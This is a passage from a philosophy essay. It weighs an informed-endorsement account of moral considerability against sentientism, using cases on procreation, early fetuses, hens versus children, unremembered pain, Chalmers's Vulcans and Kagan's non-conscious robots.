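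The two-part schema explains the asymmetry because, under it, whether someone is wronged depends on whether they object. If Wilbur creates the girl, she objects. If he creates Michael, Michael is glad and doesn't object, which means only that Wilbur hasn't wronged him. If he creates nobody, there is nobody to object.

However, this explanation may imply that it is wrong to have children at all. Any child might turn out to wish she had never been born. Carlsmith points out that if this risk counts against creating her, and the likelihood that she will be glad counts for nothing, then her possible attitudes can only count against creating her. A couple who were 99.9% sure of having a happy child would still have a reason not to try and no reason on the child's behalf to go ahead. Shiffrin, who devised the gold bars example with procreation in mind, thinks that even a happy child may have a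 complaint about the burdens that come with life.

One way out is to distinguish reasons that can require an act from reasons that merely justify it. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* points out that the asymmetry concerns requiring reasons. A child's expected gladness could then justify her parents in taking a small risk that she will regret existing, without obliging anyone to create her. This fits how people talk about having children, but the schema gives gladness no justifying role, so one would have to be added.

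Neutrality faces a further difficulty. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child who will be fairly happy, or the same child with a much happier life. If having the fairly happy child and having the very happy child are each neutral compared with having none, the two lives would seem to be equally good, but the happier one is obviously better. Carlsmith credits this argument to John Broome and regards it as strong evidence against neutrality.

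The endorsement theorist can reply that a fairly happy child has a complaint, because his parents could have made him happier. Nobody can complain if they have no child, or if they have him and make him very happy, so only those two options are acceptable. The drawback is that having a fairly happy child would be wrong if his parents could have given him a better life, but perfectly all right if they couldn't.

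Some philosophers doubt that there is an asymmetry to explain. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) thinks that it is appealing only at first sight, and that common sense actually accepts similar-looking claims that follow from more familiar principles. Carlsmith likewise suspects that neutrality about creating happy people appeals most to those who find life somewhat tiresome.

### Comparing a life with nothing

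Perhaps Michael shouldn't be glad that he exists, because existing isn't better for him than never existing. Bykvist argues in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* that nothing has even neutral value for you if you don't exist. A person whom nobody created doesn't have a welfare of zero, just as a lake that nobody dug doesn't have a temperature of zero. If Michael had never existed, there would be no level of welfare to compare with his actual one.

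Bykvist still thinks that creating people can benefit them in one sense, since it can produce things that are good for them. Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, that existing can be good for Michael without being *better* for him. He also mentions that existing might be better for Michael, even though Michael exists in only one of the two outcomes. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014) distinguish the claim that existing can be better for a person from the claim that never existing can be worse for him. The first claim is easier to accept, because if the person exists, there is somebody for whom existing is better.

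Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, rejects the idea that an outcome can be simply good for someone. Consider three ways to spend a hundred hours:

- You are unconscious until the last minute, which is moderately pleasant.
- You go through a complicated mixture of intense pain and intense pleasure.
- You are unconscious until the last minute, which is moderately painful.

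With the right details, the mixture is neither better nor worse for you than either of the others, nor exactly as good. Rabenberg says it is "on a par" with each. He also argues that anything on a par with something good for you must itself be good for you. So if the first outcome is good for you, the mixture is too, and then so is the third, which it clearly isn't. Rabenberg concludes that outcomes are only better or worse for people than other outcomes, never simply good or bad for them. If he is right, creating Michael could not have been good for him without being better for him.

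An endorsement account depends less on this dispute than a welfare-based account does. A mother can prefer that her daughter live even if she herself dies, without comparing her own welfare alive with her welfare dead. Similarly, Michael can coherently prefer the world that contains him because he loves his wife and enjoys his work, whether or not non-existence has any value for him. But he has this preference only if he exists, so it can't give him a claim on Carlsmith in the world where Carlsmith goes for a walk and Michael never exists.

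### Status that depends on the future

In *Creation Ethics*, Elizabeth Harman (1999) defines an "early fetus" as one that doesn't yet have any intrinsic properties that give it moral status. A fetus that has never been conscious might be an example. According to her *Actual Future Principle*, an early fetus has some moral status if it will become a person, and none if it will die while still an early fetus.

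Harman imagines a woman named Katherine who considers two cases. In early abortions, the fetuses seem to her not to matter morally. But when a couple already love the early fetus they intend to raise, their love seems appropriate to her, because the fetus is the beginning of their child. These views seem to conflict, but they do only if any two healthy early fetuses at the same stage must have the same moral status, which Harman denies. She concludes that early abortion needs no moral justification. Hare also reasoned from the person the fetus would become, but he found a reason against abortion.

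The principle has the odd result that a woman who wonders whether her fetus has moral status can make sure that it doesn't by having an abortion. Harman states the objection herself: "you just can't lose!" She accepts part of it, that an early abortion wrongs nobody, but denies that it would have been wrong to abort a fetus that is in fact carried to term. On her view, such a fetus has moral status only because it will become a person, so if its mother had aborted it, it would have had none.

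Harman (2020), in *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status*, replaced the principle with a broader one, on which a living being has moral status throughout its life if and only if it is conscious at some point. First Things' *When Harmonizing Brings No Harmony* (2008) had already objected that this kind of view would justify both performing an abortion and preventing the same one. Harman (2024) replies in *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter* that we should first ask whether an act would harm anything, and only then whether that thing would have moral status. On this approach, an early abortion harms the fetus, but the fetus would have no moral status.

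This seems to answer the charge about performing an abortion better than the charge about preventing one. Suppose a friend persuades the woman to continue her pregnancy. The friend has benefited a fetus that, as things turned out, has moral status. If we assess reasons to benefit in the same way, the friend had a reason to benefit the fetus, and the woman apparently had the same reason. Harman could say that this reason justifies continuing the pregnancy without requiring it, but then her view relies on the same asymmetry between gladness and regret.

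Jensen (2011), in *Decisions, Moral Status, and the Early Fetus*, objects that the principle makes it impossible to decide rationally about an abortion, because the woman would have to know her decision before she knew the status of the fetus. Harman grants that the woman can't work out what attitude to take to the fetus before deciding, and thinks this is simply her situation. This needn't stop her from deciding, just as someone considering whether to make a promise can't first check whether she is bound by it but can consider whether she will be able to keep it. The woman can consider whether she wants to be a mother and what sort of life the child would have. Harman thinks that continuing a pregnancy requires serious moral thought and that an early abortion doesn't.

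Harman's later view also applies to Alice, the baby in a coma, and again implies that whether her attacker wrongs her depends on whether he fails. Many people who accept this implication for an embryo will not accept it for Alice.

### Injuries before birth

Harman's principle was partly meant to explain why a pregnant woman who intends to have her baby shouldn't smoke. The fetus will become a person, so it already matters, and smoking harms it. If she smokes because she reasonably expects to have an abortion, and then cannot get one, she has harmed a being with moral status but is not to blame. If she hasn't decided whether to have the baby, she shouldn't smoke.

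Howard, in *Maternal Autonomy and Prenatal Harm*, discusses a puzzling example from David Wasserman. A woman who intends to have her baby plays a rough contact sport and badly injures the fetus. An abortion would have been worse for the fetus, yet the injury seems wrong and the abortion doesn't. Howard argues that the fetus has only weak claims now, but the child it becomes will have a serious complaint about the injury. If the woman has an abortion, there will be no child to have that complaint.

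An endorsement theorist can adopt this explanation unchanged. As with the trap in the woods, the victim needn't have had moral status at the time of the act. Harman thinks an explanation that relies only on later effects misses something, because the fetus itself seems to be what we shouldn't harm. That may describe how expectant parents feel, but the child's complaint already explains why the injury is wrong.

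A complaint can also depend on what else the mother could have done. In a case from McMahan, a pregnant woman has a condition that will cause her mild pain for life. One pill would cure her but kill the fetus, and another would cure her but leave the child with moderate pain for life. If she can also refuse treatment, McMahan thinks she may take the first pill but not the second. If the hospital forces her to take one and she is indifferent between them, he thinks she must take the second, because the fetus has a weak interest in living. He admits that this is paradoxical.

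Howard replies that her interests aren't all that matters. Even if neither pill is worse for her, she may not want to become a mother, and that choice has moral weight of its own. The endorsement account avoids the paradox differently. If she could have refused both pills, the child can object that his mother gave him a lifetime of pain to spare herself milder pain. If she had to take one of them, a child who is glad to be alive has no objection to her choice, although he may well have one to the hospital. She may therefore take either pill, since an early fetus that never becomes anyone has no informed version to object.

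A woman who has already injured her fetus doesn't have to have an abortion just because it would prevent her child's complaint. The child would object to the rough game, not to her decision to give birth to him, so she doesn't wrong him again by having him. Harman similarly denies that we must always ensure that our earlier acts turn out to have harmed no one. If the woman does have an abortion, the game will have wronged nobody, but she is still to blame for playing it when she expected there to be a child.

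## How much weight a being's treatment carries

On the treatment part of the endorsement test, people wrong S to the degree that S+ would object to how they treat S. This works well enough for comparing wrongs to the same being, since Ada+ can object more to her father's lie than to his grip on her arm. Comparing the objections of two different beings is harder, but anyone dividing limited money or time between them has to do it.

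Suppose a charity can prevent only one of two things: a hen spending a year in a battery cage rather than a yard, or a teacher spending a year mocking nine-year-old Leo in front of his class. An informed version of the hen would object to the cage, and an informed version of Leo would object to the mockery. The charity needs to know which objection carries more weight.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish *level* comparisons, which concern who is better off, from *unit* comparisons, which concern whose gain or loss is bigger. The charity needs a unit comparison. It seems obvious that a man who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses much less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. But if well-being consists in satisfying preferences, it is hard to say what makes this true, because each person has a separate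 ranking of how things could go and nothing connects one ranking with another. The same problem arises for the rankings that informed versions of these people would have.

### Three measures that disagree

We could try to measure an objection in any of these ways:

- *Share*: how strongly S+ objects compared with everything else S+ cares about.
- *Sacrifice*: what S+ would give up for S to have been treated otherwise.
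- *Matching*: how much of some reference harm S+ would rank as equally bad. The reference could be a minute of pain from a scald of a specified severity.

The share measure needs a scale, and *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) describes how to build one from choices between gambles. The best life that the hen's informed version can conceive of scores 1, and the worst scores 0. She then chooses between some life in the middle and a gamble between the best and the worst. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 90% chance of the best life, the life in the middle scores 0.9. If a life with a year in the yard scores 0.9 and the same life with a year in the cage scores 0.5, the cage lowers the score by 0.4 of her range.

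The figures below are invented. They assume that the hen has 600 days left to live and Leo has 27,000.

| Measure | Hen in the cage | Leo mocked at school | Whose treatment weighs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of S+'s range | 0.40 | 0.01 | The hen's, by 40 to 1 |
| Days of life S+ would give up | 300 | 450 | Leo's, by 3 to 2 |
| Equivalent minutes of the scald | 3,000 | 6,000 | Leo's, by 2 to 1 |

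The hen and Leo are the same in every row, but the hen's treatment matters forty times as much as Leo's or half as much, depending on what we ask their informed versions. The order can also change within the sacrifice measure if we count the share of remaining life instead of the number of days, since 300 days is half of what the hen has left and 450 days is less than 2% of what Leo has left.

Philosophers and economists call the share measure the *zero-one rule*. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that anyone who thinks well-being is simply preference satisfaction has to use it, provided that people's preferences fit a scale with a top and a bottom. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. Hausman mainly takes this as a reason to reject the preference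 theory, because the rule has awkward results. For instance, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than people who aren't, since whatever they have is further from the top. A commenter on a summary of the article objects that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best count for as much as a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences, but concedes that animals and humans would probably get the same weight.

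The problem about imagination is worse for an endorsement account, because S+ is supposed to be good at imagining. If the hen's informed version learns about friendship and music and can imagine lives a hundred times better than any hen's, the cage might take up 0.004 of her range instead of 0.4. The account would then imply that caging the hen matters less when her informed version better understands what she is missing.

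The sacrifice measure avoids this, and it resembles how we ordinarily judge what people care about. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) describes someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from higher education. This is a fairly sure sign that education matters a great deal to him, and Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving high priority to helping him get it. But what people will give up also depends on what they have. A millionaire might pay $10,000 to change a noisy hotel room, which is more than some people could pay to save a hand. Measuring sacrifice in days of life instead of money has the same problem, because a day may be worth more to someone who has few left.

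The matching measure works only if the reference harm is the same for everyone. If the scald hurts the hen three times as much as it hurts Leo, her 3,000 minutes are equivalent to 9,000 of his, and her treatment carries more weight than his. We could avoid this by making the reference harm a scald on Leo's arm, but the hen's informed version would then have to compare being a hen in a cage with being a boy with a scald.

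Economists call such preferences *extended preferences*. Greaves and Lederman illustrate them with Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. A ranking that includes such pairs puts different people's lives on one scale. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi thinks we can form these rankings by imagining each person's situation with that person's own attitudes and setting ours aside as far as possible. He compares this to a historian with strong political views who tries to describe past ages fairly. He expects different people to reach similar conclusions most of the time.

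Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences are coherent, but they deny that everyone would have the same ones, even with full information. They also think a theory based on these preferences must override what people prefer about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or accept an odd kind of holism that never properly grounds the link between preferences and what is better. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, accepts that judges' extended preferences may differ, and bases comparisons on several sympathetic spectators instead of one shared ranking. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, thinks that newer models, like Harsanyi's, fail to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

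Hausman raises a simpler problem. Suppose you would rather be Leo than the hen because you think the hen is having the worse time. Your preference then rests on a comparison you have already made, so it can't be what makes the comparison true. This resembles the worry that Ada+'s reasons for approving of the vaccine already explain everything her approval was supposed to explain.

### Saints and emperors

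All three measures also depend on S+'s character. Suppose that understanding makes the hen saintly. She knows that the farmer was in debt and that his customers never thought about hens, and she forgives them all. Her objection shrinks to almost nothing on every measure, although the cage was just as bad for the hen. Now suppose that understanding makes her vain instead. She regards herself as an empress and is outraged by a draughty barn.

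Neither of them need be ignorant or confused, so Harsanyi's version of idealisation wouldn't exclude them. He distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which she shows in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He thinks morality should go by true preferences, because it would be absurd to have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as very reasonable ones. By 1992 he was calling them "informed" preferences, which is a better name because a well-informed preference can still be vain.

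Harsanyi also gives no weight to true preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are. He thinks our duties to other people come from general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person, he says, still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

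This would rule out an informed hen's objection to other hens having perches. But the list includes resentment, which is awkward for an endorsement theorist because people usually object to mistreatment by resenting it. We would have to separate the wish to see the farmer suffer, which Harsanyi has good reason to exclude, from the thought that the farmer shouldn't have used the cage. The filter would also fail to exclude the empress's wish for homage, since she wishes nobody any harm. Harsanyi says that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but leaves it for another occasion.

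It is better to count only what S+ wants for S's sake. Greaves and Lederman make a similar restriction when they define the preference theory of well-being, though they admit that where to draw the line is a subtle matter. Harsanyi's discussion of caviar shows how the restriction would work. James Griffin described someone who dislikes caviar now but would love it if he trained his palate. This person's informed preferences seem to imply that caviar would be good for him, which is false while his palate is untrained. Harsanyi answers that the person's informed preference is for eating caviar *with a trained palate*, and that he doesn't like eating it without one.

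Under Railton's formula, we ask the empress what she wants for a hen with a hen's tastes, and she should ask for a perch and somewhere to scratch. The saint may change her answer too. Saints tend to forgive injuries to themselves much more readily than injuries to others, so if she thinks of the hen as someone in her care, she may well object to the cage as strongly as anyone.

This doesn't help when the vanity or the meekness belongs to S. Suppose a man claims that a waiter's sneer is as bad as a broken leg. The sacrifice measure tests his claim by asking whether he would take the broken leg to avoid the sneer, and usually he wouldn't. If he would, the endorsement theorist seems committed to giving the sneer the weight of a broken leg. The opposite case is more troubling. A cleaner who expects little from her employers may not much mind when they shout at her, even if she has all the facts.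 If shouting at her were therefore a smaller wrong than shouting at someone proud, her employers would benefit from her low expectations.

### A judge who is remote or may never exist

Ada+, the informed version of Ada, differs from her only in knowing a few facts about measles. The hen's informed version differs far more from the hen, because it has language and concepts that no hen has ever had. One might therefore give full weight to Ada+'s objections and, say, a tenth of that weight to those of the hen's informed version.

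But this would penalise a being for needing help to express itself. A newborn needs more help than Ada does, and a scald doesn't matter less because the baby can't describe it. Remoteness is better understood as a reason to doubt whether a complaint is really S's own. That doubt applies to the hen's complaint about her education but not to the one about her sore feet. A partial discount might make sense for an objection to painless slaughter, which is a harder case.

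Experience-based accounts face a similar question about how far to depart from the actual animal. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* defines a being's *capacity for welfare* as the range between the best and the worst that its life can go. In the narrowest sense of "can", a sow who will never leave her gestation crate can't have a good life, but in the broadest sense she can have a magnificent one, because a god might free her and give her the mind of a superintelligent machine. The report instead considers only the normal variation among members of a species. It also cites the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who distinguishes capacity from potential. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, since they could learn, but only a few have the capacity to play one now.

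An endorsement theorist could use the same restriction to fix the share measure. The hen's scale would then run from the worst ordinary hen's life to the best, regardless of how much her informed version could imagine. The cage would again account for 0.4 of that scale.

Someone might instead give a being's treatment less weight the less likely its informed version is to ever exist. A baby will probably grow up to be someone who can judge how her parents treated her, but a cat will never be able to judge its treatment unless people find a way to raise its intelligence while preserving its memory and personality. Someone who expects this to happen within a cat's lifetime might treat a new kitten as a potential person and care much less about a hen who will be dead in a year. If animals mattered only because of what they might become, tormenting one with no such prospects might be no worse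 than writing a novel in which a character is tormented.

The case of the hen who becomes a woman and comes to your door gives us a reason to reject this view. She needn't excuse you because you never expected her, however unlikely her arrival was. How much you are to blame depends on what you believed when you bought the eggs, and you believed the same things about the hens who never turn up. So if not expecting her is no excuse in her case, it is no excuse in theirs.

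One might reply that a low risk can be a good excuse even if it rarely satisfies the victim. A pilot who maintained his plane properly is not to blame if it hits a woman's roof, even if she is furious, because the risk was tiny. But the pilot's excuse relies on a low chance of doing harm, while the excuse at issue here relies on a low chance that anyone would complain about it. A man who steals from people with dementia could also point to a low chance of complaint, and that would not excuse him.

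The cat's owner is partly right, because if the cat may become a person, it may have decades more life to lose and may one day remember how its owner treated it. It is reasonable to multiply those extra stakes by their probability and add the result to the weight the cat's treatment already has.

### Weights from experience

The usual experience-based method multiplies the intensity of a feeling by how long it lasts. Two minutes of constant pain from a scald are twice as bad as one, and the badness of a hen's year in a cage is the total for its unpleasant moments minus the total for its pleasant ones. This method doesn't rely on what an informed version of the hen would judge, so that version's saintliness couldn't reduce the total.

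Someone still has to find out how intense the hen's feelings are, and the arguments conflict. Singer, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, thinks that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, because the human knows what is happening and what is coming. But understanding can also make pain easier to bear. A woman having a painful procedure knows why she is there and that it will end, while her dog at the vet knows neither. Rethink Priorities suggests that less intelligent animals might need stronger pains to learn from them. It also points out that a praying mantis may want to mate more strongly than any human has ever wanted anything, so theories that are based on desires face the same problem.

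Capacity for welfare doesn't settle the charity's question, because an animal with a wide range may spend its life in a narrow part of it. But it raises a disagreement much like the one in the table. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 at most and a human's can reach 100. The mouse is at 9 and the human is at 10. If we should give priority to whoever is worse off, we should help the mouse. This seems wrong to most people, because the mouse has nearly all the welfare it could have and the human has a tenth of what he could have. If we instead compare how much of its possible welfare each one has, we are using something close to the zero-one rule.

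Kagan gives beings different degrees of moral status, so that a unit of welfare matters more in a human than in a mouse. This lets him avoid the conclusion that we should help the mouse first. Rethink Priorities calls welfare weighted in this way *status-adjusted welfare*. Singer rejects the adjustment because he thinks comparable interests count equally. An endorsement theorist faces the same choice, since she could hold that equal objections count equally or that a person's objections count for more.

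Both kinds of account also have to deal with the problem of other minds. Sevilla explains that economists turned from feelings to choices partly because we can observe what a person orders in a restaurant but not how much he enjoys it. Sevilla thinks this doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose two men each have the life they would choose above all others, but one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-one rule makes them equally well off, so someone who uses it to avoid looking into people's minds has to say that the depression is irrelevant. Sevilla's own solution is to match attitudes with types of brain state. Greaves and Lederman also mention that a hedonist could compare people using similarities between their brain states. This may work for Leo and his sister, but a hen's brain is less like Leo's, and the hen's informed version doesn't exist, so it has no brain to compare.

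Another proposal, which goes back to the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, measures happiness in units of the smallest difference a being can notice. *Welfare Economics* uses it to defend comparisons between people. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that such units can make comparisons meaningful, but that this doesn't show they are the right basis for comparison. If Leo can distinguish fifty grades of discomfort and the hen can distinguish ten, his worst pain may be worse than hers, or he may make finer distinctions within the same range.

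When we don't know which comparison is right, averaging over the possibilities can give conflicting answers, depending on whose treatment we use as the unit. Suppose we think the share and matching measures are equally likely to be correct. If Leo's year of mockery is the unit, the hen's year in the cage counts for either 40 or 0.5, which averages about 20, so the charity should favor the hen by a wide margin. If the hen's year is the unit, Leo's counts for either 0.025 or 2, which averages just over 1, so the charity should favor Leo by a narrow margin.

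The same arithmetic applies to a sentientist who is unsure how much a scald hurts a hen. She has a natural reason to hold the human unit fixed, because she knows from experience how bad a scald is for a human, and her uncertainty is about hens. The endorsement theorist can give the same reason when she is unsure of the facts about a hen. This reason helps less when she is unsure which measure to use, because even if she knew everything about the hen and Leo, she would still be left with the three rows of the table.

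Hausman thinks that a theory of well-being is untenable if it can't provide ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub, in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that this standard, if correct, could undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. This reply seems to give the endorsement theorist a fair defence against a sentientist who objects only that nobody can measure S+'s objections, since nobody has measured the hen's misery either. But the endorsement theorist usually has to estimate that misery first, because the hen's informed version would mostly be objecting to it.

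## Where endorsement and experience give different answers

The hen is miserable in her cage, and her informed version objects to it. Since both are true, we can't tell from her case whether the misery or the objection makes the cage wrong. We need cases in which a being suffers but no informed version of it objects, or in which an informed version objects to something that never caused suffering.

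### Pain that nobody remembers

Iris lives for six hours with an incurable condition. She is in severe pain the whole time because a nurse who could have given her morphine goes to lunch instead. This is an easy case for an experience-based account. Iris counts because she feels pain, and the nurse wrongs her by leaving her in it.

An endorsement theorist can't ask Iris about the pain later, but can appeal to S+, a hypothetical, informed version of her. If only actual later opinions counted, the nurse would have wronged nobody. Unlike Alice, the baby in a coma, Iris has an attitude that can be idealised, since she minds the pain. S+ would know what those hours felt like and that there was morphine in the cupboard, and would surely object. The theorist can add that Iris was already objecting by screaming, and that S+ only puts the objection into words.

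The two accounts agree about Iris as long as her informed version knows the pain as Iris felt it. Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they assumed that babies wouldn't remember. A man of forty who learns that this happened to him at three days old may well not mind, since the operation saved his life and he feels fine. He knows far more than the baby did about almost everything, but he doesn't know how the pain felt, which is what mattered to the baby.

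Suppose a surgeon gives an adult patient, Paul, one drug that paralyses him and another that stops him forming memories, but no anaesthetic. He feels every cut for an hour, then wakes up cheerful and thanks her. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, points out that a major reason for anaesthetising patients is to stop them feeling the operation. On a sentientist account, forgetting spared Paul any nightmares, but the hour itself was about as bad as it would have been if he remembered it.

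Paul's actual gratitude shouldn't count for much, given how badly the cold-water students judged pain that they *did* remember. His informed version knows what happened and how it felt, but may still object less than he should. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have a one-hour painful operation later today. He would much rather have had the ten-hour operation yesterday. Most people seem to agree, and not out of ignorance, since someone could know exactly how each operation feels and still be relieved that the longer one was over. Someone judging past pain may therefore give it too little weight simply because it is over.

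We can correct for this with Railton's formula by asking what Paul's informed version would want for Paul while the surgeon is cutting. He would want an anaesthetic, which is the right answer, but we reached it only by telling him to disregard his gratitude and relief and consider only the pain. A sentientist will ask why we need the informed version if the answer depends only on the pain.

### The priority argument

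Iris and Paul suggest a general argument against treating endorsement as the ground of moral considerability:

1. If S+ objects to how someone treated S, S+ objects for a reason.
2. The reason is usually that the treatment made S suffer.
3. If that is a good reason to object, then S's suffering was already a reason, for S's sake, to treat S differently.
4. If there are already reasons of this kind for S's sake, S is already morally considerable.
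5. So S is considerable because S can suffer, and not because S+ would object.

The argument resembles the Transitivity Argument that Enoch resisted for hypothetical consent, and it goes back to Socrates, who asked Euthyphro whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious. It depends mainly on the third premise, which is difficult to deny. If Iris's pain gave the nurse no reason to fetch the morphine until an informed version of her objected, it is hard to see what that version was objecting to, since she can't have been objecting to her own objection.

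One reply is that pain is bad only because the person who has it doesn't want it. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. Dung mentions them and masochists as people whose pain may not seem bad to them. If Iris's pain was bad because she wanted it to stop, then her suffering involved an attitude from the beginning, and it is misleading to describe suffering as coming before any kind of verdict.

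In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies doubts that pain depends on desire in this way. He thinks a very primitive creature might want nothing and still feel displeasure that was bad for it. He also mentions David Lewis's imagined madman, whose pain doesn't move him to do anything about it but is surely still bad for him. Smithies believes instead that desire depends on feeling, and that wanting something for its own sake involves being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it.

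Even if Smithies is wrong, the reply isn't enough to defend the endorsement theory. The attitude that makes Iris's pain bad is her own, and she has it whether or not we imagine an informed version of her. At most, the reply shows that Iris counts morally because she minds things, which a sentientist can accept.

A better reply challenges the second premise. Suppose Helen's husband keeps a second family in another city for thirty years. He is kind to her and she never finds out. Her neighbour Joan has a faithful husband and equally happy experiences. An informed version of Helen would be furious, but not about anything Helen felt. Similarly, suppose a landlord secretly locks a tenant in every night. An informed version of the tenant may object even if the tenant never tries the door.

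Philosophers who otherwise disagree accept that cases like Helen's are possible. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues against Smithies about which beings count morally, but both use Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users convincing illusions of a good life, to conclude that two people with the same experiences can be unequally well off. McGinn, in *Sentience and Morality*, observes that duties to tell the truth and keep promises make no reference to consciousness and could apply among robots, though he allows that such duties may require a suitable psychological background.

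A sentientist can grant that Helen's husband wrongs her but deny that this explains why she counts morally. This reply is better than saying that she would suffer if she found out, because her suffering would come from discovering something that was already wrong. Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism*, distinguish the question of which beings matter from that of what is good for them. Someone can hold that knowledge is good for people, whatever it feels like, and also that nothing is good for a being that isn't conscious. On this view, Helen's case shows only that a conscious being can be wronged without having unpleasant experiences.

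The reply about deception does give the endorsement theorist informed versions of people who object for very different reasons, as Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent required. The informed Iris objects to pain, the informed Helen to a lie, and the informed tenant to a locked door. The common element may be that each person cares, or would care on learning the facts, about what someone did to them. A sentientist will say that only beings with feelings can care about anything, so we need to consider a being that seems to care but never feels good or bad.

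### Vulcans

Chalmers calls such beings *philosophical Vulcans*, after the aliens in *Star Trek*. Unlike the television characters, who control their emotions, his Vulcans feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. They are still conscious. They see, hear and think, and they pursue goals such as advancing science or helping their families because they judge these to be important.

Suppose Vera is a Vulcan who has spent twenty years cataloguing beetles, and a student burns the catalogue. She isn't upset. On a sentientist account she isn't morally considerable, so the student hasn't wronged her, although he may have wronged other people who wanted to read it. She does count on an account that requires only consciousness, and also on the endorsement account, because her informed version would object to losing work she thought worth doing. If the student broke her leg, her informed version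 would object only to the damage and the weeks away from her beetles, which seems right, since the leg wouldn't hurt.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan matters about as much as a human does. For readers who don't share that reaction, he also has an argument about a man whose feelings are extremely faint. If this man matters as much as anyone else, it is puzzling that the tiny difference between faint feelings and none should matter so much morally. If he matters much less, then presumably real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than excitable people, which is an appalling view.

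I think a sentientist should say that the man with faint feelings matters as much as anyone. Having some feeling, however faint, may be what allows things to matter to him at all, even if the strength of his feelings doesn't determine how much they matter. But the sentientist then has to explain why any feeling is needed.

Smithies tries to explain this. He begins by doubting our reactions to the killing. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour's drive, and neither has moral status. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that nobody else would be affected by the Vulcan's death, and killing her would still be about as bad. Smithies's main argument is different:

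1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. An attitude gives a being such reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure at the thought of its object.
3. Vulcans can't feel pleasure.
4. So nothing can go well or badly for a Vulcan, and a being of that kind has no moral status.

The second premise relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and takes no pleasure in the result. Smithies thinks that turning on radios is pointless from Radioman's own perspective because he takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it.

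Vera seems different from Radioman because she believes her catalogue is worth making. Smithies denies that this belief helps. If it rests on nothing, he says, it can't justify anything, and if it rests on reasons, it only passes on the justification those reasons supply. Chalmers answers that the same argument could be made against justified beliefs about mathematics, and that the usual ways of stopping such a regress should work for beliefs about value too. I find this convincing. A man who sits with a dying aunt he never liked may take no pleasure in it, or even in the thought of it, but his visit is not pointless in the way that turning on radios is.

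Smithies has a stronger case against the view that *every* conscious being counts. He imagines a blob that drifts along the ocean floor and has sensations and simple thoughts, such as that something looks red. The blob is indifferent to everything, including its own survival, and it is hard to think of anything we could do for its sake. Chalmers, however, is somewhat inclined to give even simple experience some moral status, and suggests that a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive.

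The endorsement account agrees with Chalmers about Vera and with Smithies about the blob, because Vera has attitudes that we can correct and the blob has none. If a rational version of the blob liked its experiences, the liking would come entirely from the added rationality, like the complaint of the man who used to be a rock. Smithies's first premise is a version of Railton's principle that what is good for a person must be something he would find attractive "at least if he were rational and aware". Railton also invented A+, so it is not surprising that an endorsement account excludes the blob.

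This seems to me the most plausible way to divide the two cases, and it is the endorsement account's best result so far. But the blob's indifference and Vera's commitment to her beetles are facts about the blob and Vera themselves, so we could use those facts to divide the cases without mentioning informed versions.

### Goals without experience

Vera still has conscious thoughts, unlike a philosophical *zombie*, which behaves like a human but has no experience of any kind. If a trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, Chalmers thinks we should save the human. He is much less certain about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, because even a small chance that they matter would outweigh the chicken.

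In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) describes a thought experiment that Shelly Kagan uses to argue that beings without consciousness can have moral standing. Scientists from Earth discover a civilisation of robots that have complicated aims and act on them but are not conscious. A scientist captures one and prepares to dissect it, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks the dissection would be horrendous, because even an unfelt aim can matter to the being that has it. Ladak worries that the scene is too emotive to be a good test. A begging mother would move almost anyone, and it is hard to keep in mind that she feels nothing.

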